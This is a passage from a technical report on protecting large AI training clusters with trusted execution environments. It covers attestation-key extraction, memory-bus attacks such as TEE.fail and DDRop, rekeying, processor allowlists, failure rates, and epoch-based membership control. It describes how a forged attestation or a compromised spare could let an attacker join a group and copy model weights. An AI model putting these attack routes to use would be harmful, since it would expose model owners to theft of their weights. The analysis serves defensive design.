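A third result weakens TCB recovery. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the root seed of the attestation key from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. An AMD chip's signing key changes with its firmware versions, but an attacker who has the root seed can presumably calculate the key for any patch level, including later ones. Raising the minimum TCB version would not exclude that attacker. The members would have to refuse the individual processor, if they knew which one it was, or every processor of that model.

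Some flaws call for a new program instead of new firmware. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research claiming that a malicious host can infer data from a protected virtual machine by watching its use of shared resources such as the cache. It says developers can prevent this by following Intel's guidelines when they write the software that runs inside the TEE. Members would then have to approve the new program's measurement and remove the old one, but the minimum TCB version would stay the same.

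### Physical attacks on the memory bus

Four other attacks require someone to attach a small device to the server's memory. The devices used in the first two cost $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment.

| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory; a break of AMD SEV-SNP | Intel: out of scope |
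| WireTap (2025) | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | SGX attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Brief physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key from a fully patched machine; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Intel: out of scope; AMD: no mitigation planned |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Brief physical access and control of the server's software; under $200 | Full access to an Intel TDX virtual machine and forged attestation; a smaller effect on AMD | Both: outside their threat models |

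The first two attacks work only on servers with older DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail and DDRop work on the DDR5 memory in current servers. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the DDRop researchers showed that a virtual machine under their control could pass attestation as a trusted one. They could also copy a victim's memory and restore its original state so that the victim saw no sign of tampering.

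All four attacks exploit a tradeoff in how server processors encrypt memory. To cover large amounts of memory, vendors gave up some of the protection in earlier consumer chips. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) explains that the processor can confirm that memory is encrypted but not that its contents are current. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to Intel, no microcode update could change the encryption engine in existing processors. So a full fix would require new hardware.

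Intel and AMD leave defense against these attacks to whoever guards the machines. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for Battering RAM or WireTap, and pointed out that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. It also said that an optional integrity mode on newer processors gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) refers to a technical paper in which AMD had already excluded physical attacks.

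Bruce Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is the very threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. Vendors have consistently excluded physical attacks from their threat models, but many users adopted TEEs because they did not want to trust the operator. How much the exclusion matters depends on the adversary. An outsider would need inside help to attack a well-guarded data centre, and KU Leuven (2025), one of the universities behind Battering RAM, mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes. If the parties to an agreement use attestation to check on the operator of a training cluster, the operator is the adversary and already has physical access.

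### Why a leaked attestation key is worse than a leaked session

An attacker who steals a machine's attestation key can create new members, whereas one who steals the keys of an encrypted connection can read that connection until the two nodes change keys. To create a member, the attacker signs a report that contains the approved measurement, a current nonce and their own public key, and runs the program that holds the matching private key on an ordinary computer.

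The usual checks don't catch a report forged with an extracted key, because the nonce is fresh, the connection matches the report, and the certificate chain leads to the real vendor. Chuang and colleagues extracted their Intel key from a machine whose status was "UpToDate", Intel's highest grade, so a stricter minimum TCB version would not have excluded that machine either.

The fake node then receives whatever the group gives new members. One of Signal's groups would send it the entire user database, and a key broker would release the checkpoint key. In a framework service, consortium members would still have to vote, but the fake node's identifier would look like any other replacement's.

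The attacker doesn't need access to any of the group's own machines. They can buy a server with the right processor, extract its key in private and then apply to join any group that accepts that type of processor. A vendor can revoke a chip's certificate if it knows the key has leaked, but the attacker has no reason to disclose the leak.

Someone who can forge a CPU report can also undermine GPU evidence, because they can put the hash of any GPU's evidence in the report. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation with evidence from a different computer, while their own GPU workload ran without TEE protection.

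Even if attestation keys were safe, a group secret would still be exposed in every member's memory. The validating nodes of the Secret Network, a blockchain that processes private contracts, all shared one master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from a single node's enclave and used it to get the master key, without forging any attestation report.

### What a new key protects

Microsoft suggests that members of a framework service replace the ledger secret when they remove nodes. They do this with an ordinary proposal, and the service encrypts all later transactions with the new secret.

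Changing the ledger key protects only the private entries written afterward. Anyone with a copy of the old key can still read the earlier ones, and the operator of a compromised node probably also has the encrypted ledger on disk. Re-encrypting the old entries would not help, because an attacker can keep the earlier copy.

Changing the ledger secret does not help if an attacker with a valid attestation key can still join as a new node and receive both the old and new secrets. The members have to prevent this first, for example by refusing nodes that run on the affected processor.

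Replacing the ledger secret does not change the service's private key. Every Trusted node holds this key, so one broken TEE is enough to expose it. Members can vote to renew the service's certificate, but Microsoft notes that renewal changes only the validity period, not the public key. None of the routine governance operations that Microsoft describes replaces the key pair. Disaster recovery creates a new service identity, so it appears to be the only documented way to replace a leaked service key without starting an unrelated service.

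| Secret held by a removed node | How the group can replace it | What the old copy still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The node's own key | Each node generates a new one when it starts | Nothing, once the other nodes and the users reject it |
| Ledger secret | Vote to rekey | Reading private entries from before the change |
| Service private key | Apparently only through disaster recovery | Impersonating the service to users who trust the old certificate |

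Theft of the service key would affect users directly. The thief could endorse a certificate for a fake node, and a user who checked only that the service had endorsed it would connect. The thief might also issue receipts for transactions that never happened.

Members could stop the service and deliberately start disaster recovery on patched machines. Users who had not yet replaced the old certificate could still mistake the fake service for the real one, so the members would have to tell them to stop trusting that certificate.

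### Lists of individual machines

A group can limit the damage from leaked attestation keys by admitting only processors on an approved list. On Intel hardware, the attestation evidence identifies the chip by its platform provisioning ID. A report forged with a stolen key still identifies the chip the key came from, so the group would reject it unless that chip was on the list. An attacker would therefore have to break a listed machine rather than any machine they could buy.

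The Secret Network now keeps such a list. According to Secret Network's *Allowlist and machine replacement*, the operator of a new machine submits its hashed ID as a governance proposal with a deposit of 5,000 of the network's coins. Voting lasts seven days, at least 33.4% of voting power must take part, and half of the votes must be in favour. An expedited vote lasts one day but needs a larger deposit and two-thirds in favour. After the proposal passes, someone must send a second transaction to add the machine.

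An operator can replace a listed machine without another vote. The new machine must present the old one's validator key, and the old machine then leaves the list. This avoids a week's delay after a hardware failure, but it means the vote approves an operator more than a particular processor. A dishonest operator could replace an approved machine with one they had already compromised.

Fortanix (2026), whose key-management system runs in enclaves, offers a similar list for clusters on customers' own premises. A joining node presents a hash of its processor's ID and waits as "Pending". One system administrator or a minimum number of them must approve it, depending on the configuration. If several must approve, a single refusal ends the request. Fortanix warns administrators to compare each ID with their hardware inventory before approving it, because the system can't distinguish a company's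 new server from an intruder's.

These IDs stay the same when a machine restarts, whereas a framework node gets a new key each time. The owners of the 2,048-server job could vote to approve the processors when the machines arrive, and vote again only when somebody replaces one.

A list works only if someone guards the listed machines. Chuang and colleagues recommend limiting it to processors in physically secure places, and report that several blockchain projects are introducing lists or location checks. Intel notes that owners can show which platforms they control by identifying the certificates they hold. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations endorse TEEs, because machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. With these methods, a group can learn that a known organisation runs the machine. If that organisation is the suspected attacker, the group needs someone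 else to watch the hardware.

### Proof of recovery before readmission

Framework nodes prove their TCB version once, when they join. Naboris, described in *TEE-Assisted Recovery and Upgrades for Long-Running BFT Services* (Messadi, Gerber and colleagues, 2025), makes every node attest again at regular intervals. It also replaces each node in turn, even when no one suspects a problem, because a careful intruder may go undetected.

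1. All nodes keep a shared recovery counter, and its value determines which node is due. When enough nodes' timers expire, the group raises the counter by one.
2. The other nodes exclude the node that is due from the group.
3. Software on the host starts a new virtual machine with the latest patches and puts the counter's value in the host-data field of its attestation report, which is fixed at launch.
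4. The new virtual machine generates fresh keys and sends its report to the group. The others check the measurement, the certificate chain and the counter. The old virtual machine can't pass as the new one because its report contains the wrong value.
5. Once the group has accepted the new virtual machine, it takes over the old one's data, and the old one shuts down.

An administrator who updates the code also sends the new measurement through the group's agreement protocol, so all nodes start accepting it at the same point. In tests with four nodes on AMD SEV-SNP, one recovery took about 64 seconds, compared with 19 seconds for an older method without TEEs. With a 40-second wait between recoveries, a full round took about seven minutes. Throughput remained stable except when the group changed its leader.

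A host can refuse to start the new virtual machine, but its node then stays outside the group. If too many hosts do this, the service stops but remains consistent.

Naboris protects against intruders who exploit bugs in a node's software. Messadi and colleagues exclude attacks on the TEE itself, and a thief with a leaked attestation key could forge the proof of recovery by signing a report with the correct counter. After an ordinary patch, though, regular readmission would solve the problem of stragglers. If each node also had to meet the current minimum TCB version to return, a higher minimum would apply to every member within one round, without a vote on individual nodes.

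### Groups of mixed hardware

If the vendor has no patch, a group that uses only that vendor's processors has nothing to replace them with. *TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a group that mixes TEE types and automatically removes flawed members. The prototype uses Intel SGX, Intel TDX and CSV, the TEE of the Chinese chipmaker Hygon.

TeeDAO classes a node as Trusted, Revoked or Expired. Members regularly download the vendors' signed lists of vulnerable versions, and any member that finds a newer list can submit it as evidence. The leader then proposes removing the affected nodes, and the other members check the evidence before they vote. A member can also accuse another by submitting a signed message that breaks the protocol. If the accusation is false, the accuser becomes a suspect. The nodes vote under fixed rules, so no administrator can decide alone.

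Each node in a group of 3*t* + 1 holds only a share of the secret, and any *t* + 1 shares reveal it. When the membership changes, the nodes refresh their shares without changing the secret.

With *t* = 1, the shares are points on a straight line whose value at *x* = 0 is the secret. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is 7 + 3*x*. Nodes 1 to 4 then hold 10, 13, 16 and 19. To refresh the shares, the nodes add a random line through the origin, such as 2*x*, and now hold 12, 17, 22 and 27. Any two new shares still give 7. But if an attacker stole node 1's old share, 10, and later steals node 2's new share, 17, the line through them gives 3 instead. The attacker has to steal two shares between refreshes, whereas one stolen copy of a framework service's key is enough. The real system uses the same method with very large numbers.

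This is a stronger form of rekeying because it also protects old data, as long as no attacker ever held enough shares from the same period. Signal's three-vendor split relies on a similar idea, but its groups don't vote each other's members in or out.

TeeDAO's security depends on flaws in different TEE types being unrelated, but the recent attacks TEE.fail and DDRop affected both Intel and AMD. Chuang and colleagues also found that SGX and TDX depend on the same Intel-signed enclave for attestation, so two of the three types in the prototype are not independent. Having only three types is also a problem, because with 3*t* + 1 nodes, some type must have at least *t* + 1 of them, and a flaw in that type would reveal the secret. Counting different versions of one type as separate implementations, as Xu and colleagues do, would avoid this, but a single flaw, StackWarp, affected AMD processors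 from Zen 1 to Zen 5.

The other assumption is that vendors eventually announce flaws through an authenticated channel. Intel and AMD did not treat the physical attacks of 2025 as vulnerabilities to fix, so a machine vulnerable to TEE.fail can keep its Trusted status, and the automatic removal would never start.

### Evidence against particular nodes

When the members don't know which node an attacker has broken, the ledger can sometimes help find it. IA-CCF is a variant of the Confidential Consortium Framework that Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues presented in 2022. Its nodes sign the messages they exchange while agreeing on an entry and store them in the ledger, and users get receipts that anyone can check. If two nodes sign one history for one user and a different one for another, an auditor can find the contradictory signatures by comparing the receipts with the ledger. The auditor can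 then blame the consortium members who operate those nodes, even if most of the nodes took part.

The standard framework assumes that an attested node never signs false statements, so it doesn't collect evidence of contradictory signatures. IA-CCF could identify a compromised node that tried to rewrite the ledger, and the members could then vote to remove it. It would not detect a node that only copied keys, because copying a key requires no contradictory signature. KU Leuven also notes that an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. When a hardware flaw lets attackers read memory, members have to assume that any node with that hardware may have leaked its keys.

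### One flaw in 2,048 identical servers

In the training job, that would mean every server. A ledger can replace its nodes one at a time while the others continue to work. Suppose the 2,048-server job has 32 spare servers and patches its machines in 64 batches, restarting from a checkpoint after each. If a restart takes ten minutes, the GPUs are idle for almost 11 hours in total, or about 175,000 GPU-hours. If the operators instead stop the job and patch everything in half an hour, the GPUs are idle for about 8,200 GPU-hours. The operators can stop every server at once because the encrypted checkpoints and the key broker are outside the job.

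The owners should raise the minimum TCB version during that stop. If they raise it earlier, no server will be able to get the checkpoint key when a broken cable next forces a restart. If they raise it later, they will knowingly train on flawed hardware in the meantime.

Buying servers from two vendors would keep part of the fleet available, but it would make a leak of the weights more likely. In Signal's design, an attacker has to break all three types of hardware. In a training job, every group of 16 servers has a full copy of the model in memory, so breaking either type is enough. If each type had an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw during the run, the risk to the weights would rise from 10% with one vendor to 19% with two. Splitting the secret into shares doesn't avoid this, because the GPUs have to calculate with the weights themselves.

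Changing keys or members cannot take back weights that an attacker has already copied. New checkpoint keys protect later checkpoints, and the stolen copy becomes outdated as training continues. But a copy stolen near the end of the run is almost the finished model, and the attacker can train even an early copy further elsewhere.

A complete fix for an attack like DDRop would require new processors in all 2,048 servers. Until the processors arrived, the owners could continue only if they trusted whoever controlled physical access to the machines.

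## Why quorum-based membership fits synchronous training poorly

A ledger's nodes all hold the same state, so a majority can keep running while each node is patched in turn. In the 2,048-server job, each server holds a different part of the model or works on different data. If one stops, no other server can supply its contribution, so the next collective operation cannot finish, even though the other 2,047 servers are a majority.

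### Every server or a majority

Adding machines makes a ledger harder to stop but a training job easier to stop. A ledger that grows from five nodes to seven can lose three nodes instead of two. A training job that doubles in size stops about twice as often. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives the relationship as

MTBF<sub>cluster</sub> = MTBI<sub>chip</sub> / *N*<sub>chip</sub>,

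where MTBF<sub>cluster</sub> is the mean time between failures of the whole cluster, MTBI<sub>chip</sub> is the mean time between interruptions of one chip, and *N*<sub>chip</sub> is the number of chips.

Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, the running example would stop 4.7 times a day, or about once every five hours. Five ledger nodes failing at the same rate would together have one failure every 87 days, and the service would keep running through it.

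The leader of a ledger commits an entry as soon as a majority of nodes has acknowledged it, so a slow follower does not delay the commit, whereas a training step ends only when the slowest server finishes. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training that model family, a single slow machine can hold back thousands of other GPUs. *MCCL* (2026) cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, which is more than 200 steps of 20 seconds. A server can pass every attestation check and still cause such a slowdown, and a rule like Signal's, which removes only silent nodes, would not remove it.

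Using the ledger's solution for training would take too much hardware. A five-node ledger keeps five copies of its state, which takes four extra machines. Five copies of every position in the training job would take 8,192 extra servers, and even one spare copy of each would double the hardware. Some researchers have tried partial redundancy. Salpekar and colleagues mention Bamboo, which repeats some of the computation so that a failure loses nothing, but this slows training when nothing fails.

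### How often large jobs stop

Over 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every 3.1 hours, and 47 planned ones for maintenance or configuration changes. It attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The cluster was the same size as the one in the running example, so each minute of waiting wasted the same 273 GPU-hours.

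That run had about 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, so Meta's later rate of 2.3 is roughly 40% lower. Salpekar and colleagues write that faulty GPU computation used to be the top cause, and that they reduced it to 7.4% of interruptions by addressing specific faults and quickly isolating misbehaving GPUs. But clusters have grown faster than reliability has improved. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes. Scaling up their 32,000-GPU figure would give one about every 50 minutes, so either servers in the larger cluster fail almost three times as often or the two figures measure different things.

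*MCCL* cites a calculation that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. *Mycroft* (2025) cites a Microsoft report of a failure every 45 minutes.

| Job | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month run (2025) | 9,600 | Not comparable | 97% |
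| Meta, recurring job (2026) | About 32,000 | About 2.5 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, restarting every server (estimate) | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |

The figures for Llama 3's productive time and for ByteDance come from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Stopping the whole training run after each failure is tolerable up to about 32,000 GPUs but not at 100,000, because restarts then take up to ten of every 18 minutes.

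A training run can lose much of its time even when it restarts quickly after failures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 21.9-day pretraining run with 103 recoveries, or one every 5.1 hours. The median time from failure to the first new step was 9.7 minutes. If every recovery had taken that long, restarts would have consumed about 3% of the run. But the run's goodput, the share of time spent on steps that counted towards the final model, was only 77%. The remaining losses must have come from repeated work, interruptions much longer than the median, and other operational events.

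In the running example, suppose a restart takes ten minutes and the job saves a checkpoint every ten minutes, so it repeats five minutes of work on average. At 4.7 interruptions a day, this would waste about 5% of the run. If each replacement also needed a human vote, as a Confidential Consortium Framework service requires by default, and the vote took half an hour, the job would waste another 10%. For a training job, the time that membership rules add to each restart matters more than their overhead in normal use.

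### How a job changes its members today

Most training on NVIDIA hardware uses NCCL, the company's library for collective operations. NCCL organises GPUs into communicators, which are groups with a fixed list of members. NVIDIA's *Creating a Communicator* describes how to set one up. Each of the *n* GPUs gets a number from 0 to *n* − 1, called its rank. One process generates a unique ID, and the application sends it to all the others. Every GPU then uses the ID to report its address so that the members can find one another, a step called rendezvous. With thousands of GPUs, these simultaneous reports create a bottleneck, so NVIDIA now lets applications spread them over several IDs.

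NCCL's group ID is not evidence of what code its holder runs, and the application can distribute it over any channel. In an attested job, the software would have to send the ID only to servers on the member list, over connections that end inside their enclaves. The group's later traffic also crosses a network the operator controls. The documentation for NCCL 2.32 lists TLS support and an encryption setting.

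According to NVIDIA's *Building Scalable and Fault-Tolerant NCCL Applications*, the members of a communicator cannot change once it exists. If one GPU fails, the healthy ones receive an error or hang, and each must abort its own communicator before they can form a new one.

1. The job detects the failure. ByteDance's engineers compared their real-time checks with a baseline that could wait about 30 minutes for a timeout, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). In the running example, a 30-minute wait would waste about 8,200 GPU-hours.
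2. The operators or their software find the faulty machine, which is hard because every GPU appears stuck. Meta's tool collects records from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which GPU the others are waiting for. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.
3. A new server takes the faulty one's place. If Meta returned all its GPUs to the company's cloud and asked for a new set, this could take five minutes, so it keeps standby machines. The developers of the K2 model did the same on a smaller scale, with 60 servers in use and four in reserve, as *LLM360 K2* (2025) explains.
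4. The servers build new communicators. With Meta's customised version of NCCL, this took 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000. Other software can be far slower. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which it took 1,000 seconds for only 2,048 GPUs.
5. Every server loads the last checkpoint and the job runs its first step, which can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds because the software has to compile code and prepare data.

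### Continuing with fewer servers

AMD's *Fault tolerance and elastic training* describes this full restart as the simplest of three approaches. Another restarts training without ending the running processes. The most advanced, elastic training, lets a job continue after losing some of its servers and add new ones later.

NCCL can now change a group without a full restart. `ncclCommShrink`, added in version 2.27, creates a smaller communicator from the surviving GPUs, which pass it a list of ranks to exclude. An optional flag cancels operations that are still hanging. `ncclCommGrow`, introduced in NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.29.2*, adds GPUs to an existing group. One member generates a new ID for the new GPUs, and all members, old and new, call the function together while no other operation is running.

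Ranks are not stable identities under these functions. According to NVIDIA's *Communicator Creation and Management Functions*, shrinking a communicator renumbers the remaining servers to close the gap, and growing it places new servers after the last existing rank. A replacement server would therefore get a different rank from the one it replaced. An attested member list should identify each server by its public key and its position in the model, and let the library assign ranks.

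Shrinking a communicator also doesn't restore the part of the model that the lost server held. If one of the 16 servers in a group drops out, the other 15 can form a smaller communicator, but they can't keep training because a sixteenth of their copy of the model is missing. The other 127 groups still have that part, so the job can continue without this group.

Several systems use this redundancy. torchft, a project by the developers of the machine-learning framework PyTorch, checks at every step which workers are still sending signals, according to a copy of its description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The remaining workers rebuild their communication group, and a returning worker copies its state from a healthy peer. PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama* reports training a model through about 2,000 artificial failures, one roughly every 15 seconds, without checkpoints.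 The test used L40S GPUs, which are less powerful than those in large training clusters, so it is better evidence that the method works than of its overhead at scale. According to Salpekar and colleagues, Google has also reported that its system for training Gemini continues with fewer groups of chips after a local failure.

Salpekar and colleagues ran the largest published test. They divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas of 8,192 and killed one replica. Within a replica, they still required every GPU to succeed. After a failure, one GPU checks whether all the others in its replica have finished exchanging gradients, the proposed changes to the weights. The replica applies the update only if all of them have, and otherwise retries the step.

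The rule is looser between replicas. At the start of each step, every replica reports its next step number to a consensus service on separate machines. Those with the highest number go ahead, and the others catch up. Suppose three replicas are about to train step 100 while the fourth is still at step 96. While the three train, the fourth copies their state from the end of step 99, then contributes a gradient of zero to the exchange. Since all four start from the same weights and receive the same total gradient, they finish step 100 with identical models.

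The three healthy replicas lose little time this way. A replica that skips four steps needs only their result, whereas a ledger node that has fallen behind must apply every entry it missed. In an attested job, the healthy servers would have to encrypt their state before it left protected memory and check that the recipient was on the current list. The weights would then pass between servers without a request to the key broker, so only the list would prevent an unauthorized server from receiving them.

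Salpekar and colleagues report that their method cuts the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three and raises productive time at 100,000 GPUs from 44% to 80%. The 80% assumes that the job stalls for three of every 18 minutes and runs with 11 of its 12 replicas for seven more:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%.

(The published formula has 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%.) The stall was longer in the actual test, where detecting the failure and repeating the step took about three minutes and readmitting the replica added about 100 seconds. By the same formula, a stall of four minutes and 40 seconds gives about 72%. Salpekar and colleagues could expect a total of three minutes after fixing two problems that had added 45 seconds each, but they had not yet rerun the test.

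Training with a varying number of replicas could also harm the model, since some steps use less data. Researchers tested this by training smaller models on 256 GPUs and removing up to three replicas at a time for as long as 4,000 steps. The results fluctuated during the failures but returned to normal afterwards, and lowering the learning rate while replicas were missing reduced the fluctuations. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether this holds for a model with trillions of parameters, because nobody can afford to repeat such a run for comparison.

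### A majority of groups

Redundancy between groups gives a training job something similar to a quorum, but the rule of the highest step number is meant to keep training moving, not to protect against a hostile operator. It assumes that all replicas use the same honest consensus service. An operator who ran that service could falsely tell one group that all the others had failed, creating the kind of isolated copy described earlier.

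The training code could prevent this by using the ledger's majority rule. Each enclave would refuse to apply an update unless gradients had arrived from more than half of the groups on the member list, or at least 65 of 128. No isolated group could then continue, and if the operator split the cluster into two halves of 64, both would stop. The rule would have almost no downside, since a job that had lost half its servers would be better off restarting anyway. But the details would need careful checking, because a replica can repeat a step after a failure and might take part in two different versions of the same step.

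Some methods give groups more independence, which makes isolation harder to detect. In DiLoCo, which torchft also supports, groups train separately for many steps between exchanges of results. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulated several such groups and found that goodput stayed high as the number of chips increased, because a failure stopped only one group. However, a group that normally works alone for hundreds of steps would take that long to notice that the operator had cut it off. The owners would have to treat the maximum number of steps between exchanges as a security limit as well as a technical one.

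### Consensus outside the training loop

A training job therefore does not need its 2,048 servers to vote. The small replicated service that protects the member list against rollback can also decide on changes to that list. The service could be a five-node Confidential Consortium Framework ledger or an enclave group like Signal's, with its own quorum and rules for replacing nodes. NVIDIA's guide to fault-tolerant applications also puts this decision outside the communicators, in a monitoring component that signals the workers when to add or remove members. But that component only tracks health and load, so an attested version would also have to check permission.

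The service divides the run into membership epochs, periods during which the server list is fixed. For each epoch, it commits one record with the server list and the other items the operator must not be able to roll back. The record should also name the epoch's starting checkpoint, since all 2,048 servers have to load the same one.

The servers read the record only at the start of each epoch, so consensus doesn't affect the speed of a training step. The delay from consensus would matter if the service required a commit at every step. Meta's consensus check for 100,000 GPUs at first took nine seconds, almost half of a 20-second step, before its engineers reduced it to 0.7 seconds. The weights should never go through the service, because a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and every step changes all of it.

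This separation also lets the job continue if the service fails. If the service loses its quorum for ten minutes in the middle of an epoch, the servers keep training. The outage causes harm only if a server fails during those ten minutes, which has a probability of about 3% at 4.7 interruptions a day. If the service also authorises training for only a limited number of steps, to protect against isolated copies, the servers have to renew the authorisation in the background well before it runs out.

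Changing epochs in a fully synchronous job is simpler than changing a ledger's voting nodes. A ledger keeps running during the change, so it needs majorities in both active configurations. A fully synchronous job stops between epochs, and two epochs cannot run at once because every step needs every server. Once one server has moved from epoch 41 to epoch 42, no step in epoch 41 can complete. Elastic training can run without every server, so it has to rely on the minimum number of groups to keep two epochs from running at once.

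### Replacing one server

Suppose the server in position 1,137 fails during epoch 41 because a memory module in one of its GPUs breaks. Much of the work of replacing it can happen before the failure. The owners approved the spare server's processor when the machine arrived. The spare has already booted the approved image, attested its CPU and eight GPUs, received a certificate and started the training software. The service lists it as a spare, with no position or keys.

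| Step | Does the job wait? | Time | GPU-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, boot and attest the spare; start its software | No | Done in advance | None |
| Detect the failure by timeout | Yes | 60 seconds | 273 |
| Identify the failed server | Yes | Up to 25 seconds | 114 |
| Commit epoch 42, read the record, check certificates, release checkpoint keys | Yes | About 10 seconds | 46 |
| Build communicators, load the checkpoint, start the trainer | Yes | 4.2 minutes | 1,147 |
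| Repeat the steps since the last checkpoint | Yes | 5 minutes on average | 1,365 |
| Repair and attest the failed server | No | Hours or days | None |

The times for detection and identification come from Meta. The 4.2 minutes is the median trainer startup time in *Beam Model Technical Report*, whose hardware may differ from the example's. The ten seconds for the membership steps is an estimate based on ledger and certificate timings, and a badly overloaded key broker could take longer.

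In total, the failure wastes about 2,900 GPU-hours, and the membership steps account for less than 2% of that. Their share stays this small only if the service can commit the new epoch by a rule, without a vote. A half-hour wait for votes would add 8,200 GPU-hours, almost quadrupling the total. The rule could be "any listed spare may take the place of a server that has stopped", and the owners could review the ledger afterwards.

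Because the operator chooses when to declare a server dead, it could use this rule to collect all 16 parts of the model with one compromised spare. The service should therefore assign positions itself and limit how often one processor can change position. This attack would also leave an unusual pattern of replacements in the ledger.

If the operator only disconnected the old server, the server still holds its part of the weights, but its epoch-41 certificate no longer admits it. If the server actually failed, it may return after a repair or just a reboot, which was usually enough to fix the kernel faults in Meta's job. It then has a new key and has to join the pool of spares like any other machine.

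The list of approved processors can also keep out faulty machines that attestation would not detect because they run the approved code on genuine hardware but calculate wrongly. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions, all involving invalid numbers or silently corrupted data, to seven hosts, and some investigations took several days. The service would have to block such a machine by processor ID, since it gets a new key each time it restarts.

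Two spares would not be enough for a job of this size. If each of the 4.7 daily interruptions took a server out of service for two days, about nine servers would be missing at any time. A pool of 32 spares would leave a comfortable margin and require less than 2% more hardware.

With elastic training, the other 127 groups could continue while the spare joined the damaged one. Based on the times Salpekar and colleagues expect after their fixes, the whole job would stall for about 90 seconds when the server failed and 100 seconds when its group returned, wasting about 870 GPU-hours. The damaged group would waste only about 20 more by sitting idle for ten minutes. Each failure would need two epoch changes, one to remove the group and one to readmit it with the new server. Meta settled on 10 to 20 large replicas because smaller ones need more memory per GPU, so a real job might lose more than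 1/128 of its capacity with each failure.

### Removing a server in the middle of an epoch

With fixed epochs, the owners cannot remove a server from a fully synchronous job without stopping the job. In a ledger, a vote to expel one of five nodes takes effect within moments while the other four continue. In the training job, the service can record the expulsion immediately, but the server remains a full participant until the epoch ends, receiving the gradients and holding its part of the weights.

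The owners can stop the job at once, which wastes around 2,500 GPU-hours on the restart and repeated work. They can let the servers save a checkpoint first, which reduces the loss to about 1,150 GPU-hours but gives the suspect server a little more time. Or they can wait for the next failure, which wastes no extra GPU-hours and takes about five hours on average. Waiting makes sense if the server has only missed a firmware deadline. If the owners think someone is reading its memory, they should stop the job immediately, although the current weights may already have been copied.

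An operator who benefits from the suspect server could try to keep epoch 41 running by blocking the order to stop. If the servers need a new authorisation every 180 steps, as suggested for isolated copies, the service can withhold it and the job will stop within an hour.

Many changes can wait for a stop that would happen anyway. *TrainMover* (2024) counts urgent security patches and firmware updates among the planned interruptions that training jobs already have. The owners could prepare a new minimum TCB version or a new code version in advance and have the service include it in the record for the next epoch. With an average of 4.7 random interruptions a day, the chance of a job going 24 hours without an epoch boundary would be less than 1%.

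Elastic training reduces the compute wasted by an expulsion, but it removes healthy servers along with the suspect one. The job could drop the suspect server's whole group after a stall of about 1.5 minutes, which would waste about 410 GPU-hours, and the group's 15 healthy servers would wait for a replacement.

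## Shared control over who joins a training cluster

If listed spares can replace failed servers without a vote, whoever writes the list and the replacement rule decides which servers join. An operator who controls both can admit any machine running any program, and the enclaves will enforce that choice. Several parties could share this control, as consortium members do in a Confidential Consortium Framework service. Their votes could keep the operator from secretly changing the training code or adding servers beyond an agreed number. But a vote covers only one cluster, and it binds the operator only if the cluster needs something the voters control, such as a key.

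### Proposals for joint control

An early version of the idea appears in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda. In its example, two institutes that worry about each other's risk-taking each give the other some control over its own use of a new technology. In the simplest case, a program runs only after several users have entered their passwords.

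*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies this to training runs. AI chips would start a large run only after every required party had signed it cryptographically. The parties might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Nuclear weapons have similar locks that need more than one authorised person to open. The proposal is explicitly speculative and meant only for extreme scenarios.

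*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the check in a second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with each AI chip. The chip's owner, a group of governments or anyone in between could set the rules. For large training runs, the chip might require a licence signed by all or most of the governments in the group.

Four of the eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) would require an authority to approve training before it starts. A vote on cluster membership would go further, because it would also cover changes to the servers and code during the run.

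### What companies agreed to in 2026

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

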